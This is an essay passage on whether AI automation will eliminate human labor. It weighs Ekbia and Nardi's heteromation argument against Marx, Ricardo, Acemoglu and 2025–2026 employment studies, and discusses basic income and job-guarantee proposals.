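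The example is out of date, because an AI agent can now search a company's records for unmet demand and draft a plan to serve it. Wright anticipated something like this, conceding that future machines might create surplus value for a time and that the distinction between human and machine labor will probably disappear eventually. This concession seriously weakens the argument about automation. If labor is the source of profit only because people are more adaptable than machines, the claim about profit holds only while they remain so, and it gives no separate reason to think that capital will always need workers.

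A weaker version of the argument does not depend on Marx's theory of value. Companies need customers, and most customers pay with wages, so if companies dismissed nearly everyone, they might struggle to sell what they made. But income can come from other sources. The writer Martin Ford, for example, proposes a basic income partly to keep consumers spending if automation takes their jobs. The need for buyers is therefore a reason to distribute income, but it gives an employer no particular reason to hire.

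### Other reasons why work persists

Spencer (2018), in *Fear and hope in an age of mass automation*, reaches a conclusion close to Ekbia and Nardi's without assuming that labor is the only source of value. He expects technology to damage the quality of work more than it reduces the quantity. The historical evidence so far supports him. He cites estimates that output per hour rose fifteenfold in the United States and eighteenfold in Europe between 1870 and 1998, while annual hours per worker fell by only a little more than half.

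Technology creates some work directly. Spencer draws on the labor scholar Ursula Huws, who points to the people who mine the materials for a device, sell it and dispose of it. Cheap labor also discourages investment, which is why Britain still has hand car washes. Spencer imagines a future with many more low-paid jobs in cleaning, cooking, babysitting and dog-walking.

Jobs such as dog walking don't have to be heteromated, with the worker as a hidden part of an automated system. Many people could therefore keep working even if Ekbia and Nardi are wrong that automated systems depend on human labor.

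Low wages can slow automation, but they can fall only so far before workers cannot live on them. Once a machine costs less than that minimum, no acceptable pay cut will save the job. Software may reach this point sooner than a mechanical car wash, because a company with a trained model can run another copy for the price of the computing.

Economists who reject Marx's theory can explain why work persists by pointing to new tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose model Pasquinelli summarizes, distinguish three effects of technology. Machines displace people from existing tasks, but they also lower costs and prices, which increases demand for goods and therefore for labor. They also create new tasks for people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Data work is a fair example, since there was little demand for labeled pictures until software could learn from them.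 But new tasks may not appear as fast as old ones disappear, and machines may learn to do the new ones too.

Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, uses Marx and the earlier British economist David Ricardo to describe two possible outcomes of automation. In Liu's reading, Marx thought mass technological unemployment unlikely under capitalism, because displaced people would offer their labor so cheaply that somebody would hire them. The new jobs might not go to the same people, however, and Marx wrote that they were of more benefit to "those who succeed the displaced men."

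Ricardo at first thought machinery would benefit everyone, since cheaper goods would leave people with money to spend on the products of new industries. He later concluded that an owner's profits could stay steady while the income available for wages shrank. Displaced workers would then depend for jobs on how others spent their money. He thought rich people who hired servants would support more jobs than those who bought furniture, and that wars would create work too.

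Liu sees no contradiction between AI's present need for labor and companies' efforts to eliminate labor. OpenAI relied on low-paid trainers in developing countries while its products took work from online freelancers. Liu adds that AI may be labor-intensive "especially in the early or middle phase" of its development. Ekbia and Nardi's argument needs this qualification, because a large workforce training AI today is compatible with either Marx's future or Ricardo's.

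Ricardo also observed that horses could replace farm workers. Tractors began replacing horses in the 1920s, and the number of horses fell while human employment grew. Liu takes this as a sign that human labor is much more versatile than a horse's. That is true, but tractors could only pull things, whereas AI developers are trying to build versatile machines.

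## What the argument implies for forecasts of AI unemployment

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) cite both to show how far apart the forecasts are.

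Ekbia and Nardi's argument that automation reorganizes labor doesn't directly answer Amodei's forecast about paid jobs and unemployment, because they were mostly writing about work that employment statistics leave out.

### Exposure, jobs, unemployment and effort

Forecasts of AI unemployment often run together four quantities:

- Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could perform or speed up.
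- Paid jobs are the positions that employers fill.
- Unemployment counts people who have no job and are looking for one.
- Total human effort includes unpaid work as well as paid.

An occupation highly exposed to AI can gain jobs if its product becomes cheaper and people buy much more of it. Jobs can also disappear without adding to unemployment, for instance when people retire early or stop looking for work.

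In their 2017 post, Nardi and Ekbia responded to an exposure estimate from the McKinsey Global Institute. The institute had estimated how much of each occupation's work "currently demonstrated technology" could do, from almost none for psychiatrists and legislators to all of it for sewing machine operators. It concluded that in about 60 percent of occupations, machines could take over at least 30 percent of the activities.

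That claim is much weaker than a forecast that most jobs are in danger. If every occupation involved the same amount of work, the figures would imply only that machines could do at least 18 percent of all activities (30 percent of 60 percent), though the true share could be far higher. McKinsey itself expected that people would still be needed to work alongside machines.

Nardi and Ekbia replied that people were already doing so, "but they are not getting paid for it, or not very much." They thought McKinsey had overlooked self-service, online reviews, microwork and other labor that supports computer systems. They called the contest between AI and people a "false battle" that distracted from the changing terms of work.

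McKinsey's percentages describe what machines can do, and Ekbia and Nardi's criticism would not change them. It does affect how to interpret them, because a company can remove an activity from an employee's job without a machine taking it over, sometimes by having the customer do it.

### An invented shop

Suppose a shop pays its cashiers for 100 hours of work a week. It installs self-checkout machines and cuts the cashiers' time to 20 hours, while customers spend 90 hours a week scanning and bagging their own groceries. Paid work falls by 80 hours, but the total human work of checking out rises from 100 hours to 110, because customers are slower than trained cashiers.

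The effect on jobs depends on what the manager does next. If five cashiers had each worked 20 hours a week, the shop could keep one and dismiss four, or keep all five for four hours a week each. The wage bill would fall equally either way, but no job would disappear if the shop kept all five. Dismissing four people would raise unemployment by four only if all of them looked for work and failed to find it.

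Self-checkout adds less than 90 hours to the time customers spend shopping if they used to spend those hours waiting in line. Even then, the shop receives work that it used to pay for.

Self-checkout has worked somewhat like this in practice. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) interviewed 22 current and former American cashiers for *Pseudo-Automation*, which describes the machines as shifting tasks to unpaid customers and connects this shift to heteromation. By one industry measure, 96 percent of American grocery stores offer self-checkout, which handles 29 percent of grocery transactions. The cashiers' work became harder because they had to help several customers at once and watch for theft, while the ordinary lanes got more of the difficult purchases. Target, Walmart and other retailers have since cut back on the machines, often citing theft and losses.

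Ekbia and Nardi could therefore be right about self-checkout even if four cashiers remain out of work. If the same thing happened across the economy, there would be mass unemployment even though people still did a great deal of work for companies. Their argument is compatible with what Keynes called technological unemployment, and it does not by itself refute a forecast like Amodei's.

Ekbia and Nardi do not seem to deny that machines can put people out of work. In the 2015 paper on robots, Ekbia and colleagues cite the argument that machines are "undeniably replacing human jobs" without disputing it, then discuss the depression and anxiety that unemployment and insecure work can cause.

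### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) controlled for shocks to individual firms and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

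*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, revised in August 2026 with data through June, found that young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap had widened steadily over the year, mainly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers.

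In the same revision, the researchers report no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. They also list several reasons for caution: the gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive, not causal.

A relative decline in employment also need not mean that fewer people are working. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the employment of young people in highly exposed jobs with that of young people in other jobs, then subtracts the same difference for older workers. In the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate, this method shows a clear decline for young people in exposed jobs. Their employment was nearly unchanged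 in absolute terms, and the relative decline arises largely because other groups did better.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, found something similar in 154 million employment records from 41 countries. When a company adopted AI, its foreign affiliates ended up with a smaller share of junior workers than comparable affiliates of other companies. This was mainly because they added senior staff, not because they cut junior staff.

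Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same household survey and found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026 either. They compared June, July and August with earlier summers, and new graduates with older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but fell outside the official definition of unemployment made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but these comparisons still showed no significant increase.

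#### Two Danish studies

Researchers in Denmark can match surveys of AI use with official records of who works where, and two teams using such data reached different conclusions. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and teaching. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the tools arrived and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours through December 2024. They could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Young people were losing ground in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but workplaces that adopted chatbots were not driving the decline.

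Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, instead followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far employment later departed from it. Compared with firms that did not use AI, adopters' employment was 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, and again came from reduced hiring. Employment at adopters fell 25 percent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 percent below in others.

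The later data probably explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the gap that Bonin and colleagues found was already opening when Humlum and Vestergaard's study ended. The two studies also measured adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbots, while Bonin and colleagues relied on firms' reports of their own AI use. A small firm that adopts AI may have been planning to grow more slowly anyway, and Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap.

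They found that the shrinking firms employed too few people to affect total Danish employment. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, took this to mean that workers the adopters did not hire had found jobs elsewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on the national total and not on tracking those workers.

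Some of the Danish results do support the idea that automation reorganizes labor. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they had taken on new tasks because of the chatbots, such as checking AI output or writing rules for using AI. Most users also spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. This is paid work by regular employees, so it fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of new tasks better than it fits heteromation.

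#### Missing jobs and call centers

White-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that estimates white-collar employment is 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. The report's researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place," but cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

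Call center work is an example of a whole occupation in decline. In October 2026 the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported that worldwide call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak and had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* also traces where workers in middle-income countries went. Half of those who moved ended up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. These shares include only people who moved, so they do not measure how many found no work.

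The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. AI could also help some offshore workers. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when software helps people work across languages. The worldwide total is falling for now, but by much less than one would expect if AI could already replace most agents.

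These findings do not yet match Amodei's forecast, which runs until 2030, but they suggest that unemployment is a poor early warning of AI's effect on jobs. When employers adjust by hiring less, the first people affected are those who have not yet been hired. Some of them take worse jobs or stay in school, so they may not be counted as unemployed.

### If AI could do nearly every task

The strongest case against the lasting importance of human labor concerns artificial general intelligence, which does not exist yet. The term usually means AI that can do nearly every task people can do. Simple economic reasoning shows why such AI could make most labor unnecessary, even if all the evidence so far is reassuring.

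Suppose, again with invented figures, that an analyst needs ten hours to write a report and an AI system can write an equally good one with $50 of computing. An employer then has no reason to pay the analyst more than $5 an hour. If the cost of computing halves, that limit drops to $2.50. Retraining does not help, because computing costs limit wages in the same way in every other occupation that AI can do.

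People might still find work because computing power is limited. Its owners will use it where it earns the most, which could leave the less profitable work to people. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is a good reason to doubt that every job would vanish. But it guarantees only that hiring someone is worthwhile at some wage, which may be too low to live on.

The outcome is very different if a few necessary tasks still require people. If a hospital spends ten hours of staff time on each patient and AI takes over nine of those hours, the hospital needs only a tenth of its staff to treat the same number of patients. But it can't treat anyone without the remaining hour, and the people who provide it could be very well paid. If AI then learns to do their work, the cost of computing limits their pay too.

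Wages could hold up, or even rise, until automation is almost complete, and then fall sharply. Employment data from 2026 therefore cannot refute forecasts of AI unemployment. Ekbia and Nardi's examples of hidden work cannot refute them either, because that work may be the remaining part that AI has not yet automated.

AI has progressed quickly on one measure, the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it. In its original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty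 and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

However, the models are still better at coding than at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgment of this kind may be part of the tenth hour, at least for now.

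Better models also take time to change how organizations work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will be transformative, but argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than progress in capabilities will. Data on Danish firms offer some support for this. The share using AI rose quickly, from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, but about half of the adopters said it had not been profitable so far.

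The slowness of institutions is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI unemployment will come soon, but it mainly concerns timing. Institutions that change slowly could give people years to adapt and still end up needing very little of their labor. A new company with hardly any employees would also have fewer old habits to change.

### What Ekbia and Nardi would do about it

In the 2015 paper, Ekbia and colleagues imagined three futures for care robots such as PARO. In the first, nursing homes decide that a robot is enough and remove people from the work, as many factories have. Ekbia and colleagues ask why paying people to look after the most vulnerable is "too expensive" in a society that sets no limit on what the wealthy may spend. In the second, which the researchers thought likely while jobs were scarce, nursing homes accept that robots need human help and simply expect people to provide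 it. In the third, employers recognize the work, raise wages and reward the skill of using robots well.

Ekbia and Nardi clearly prefer the last of these. They reject as nostalgic the idea of keeping robots only for jobs that people can't or won't do. They also point to France, where the law allows household members to be paid for domestic work and care. But higher wages for helping a robot are useful only while the robot needs help. If nursing homes can run without human workers, there will be no hidden labor to pay for.

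The 2017 book goes further. According to Irani, its chapter "Utopias" calls for taking food, housing and care out of the market and supports a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. A basic income would help a dismissed cashier as much as an unpaid reviewer. Of Ekbia and Nardi's proposals, it depends least on whether they are right about the lasting need for labor.

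Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, would put jobs before cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he wants governments to use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create work in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that tight job markets "give workers options" and let them demand better pay. A basic income could also make it easier to refuse a bad job, if it were large enough. Sperling's plan could work even if AI becomes very capable, since voters may want people to care for the old even if robots are cheaper, but those jobs would then depend on public budgets.

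Irani welcomes the chapter's aims and its criticism of reformers who would leave advanced technology under capitalists' control. But she is unsatisfied that Ekbia and Nardi argue mainly with economists and business writers, and not with the movements already fighting for democratic control of technology. She also objects that they dismiss indigenous movements as "disconnected" and "doomed." Her counterexamples are Standing Rock, where Native activists used media, environmental reports and alliances to fight an oil pipeline, and the Tribal Digital Village, which she cites as an example of indigenous people building technology that supports their sovereignty.

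Irani's criticism matters more if the pessimistic forecasts are right. Workers won shorter hours partly because they could strike and employers needed their labor. People whose labor nobody needs would have to win and keep a basic income by other means. The campaigners at Standing Rock, for example, did not rely on withholding their labor.
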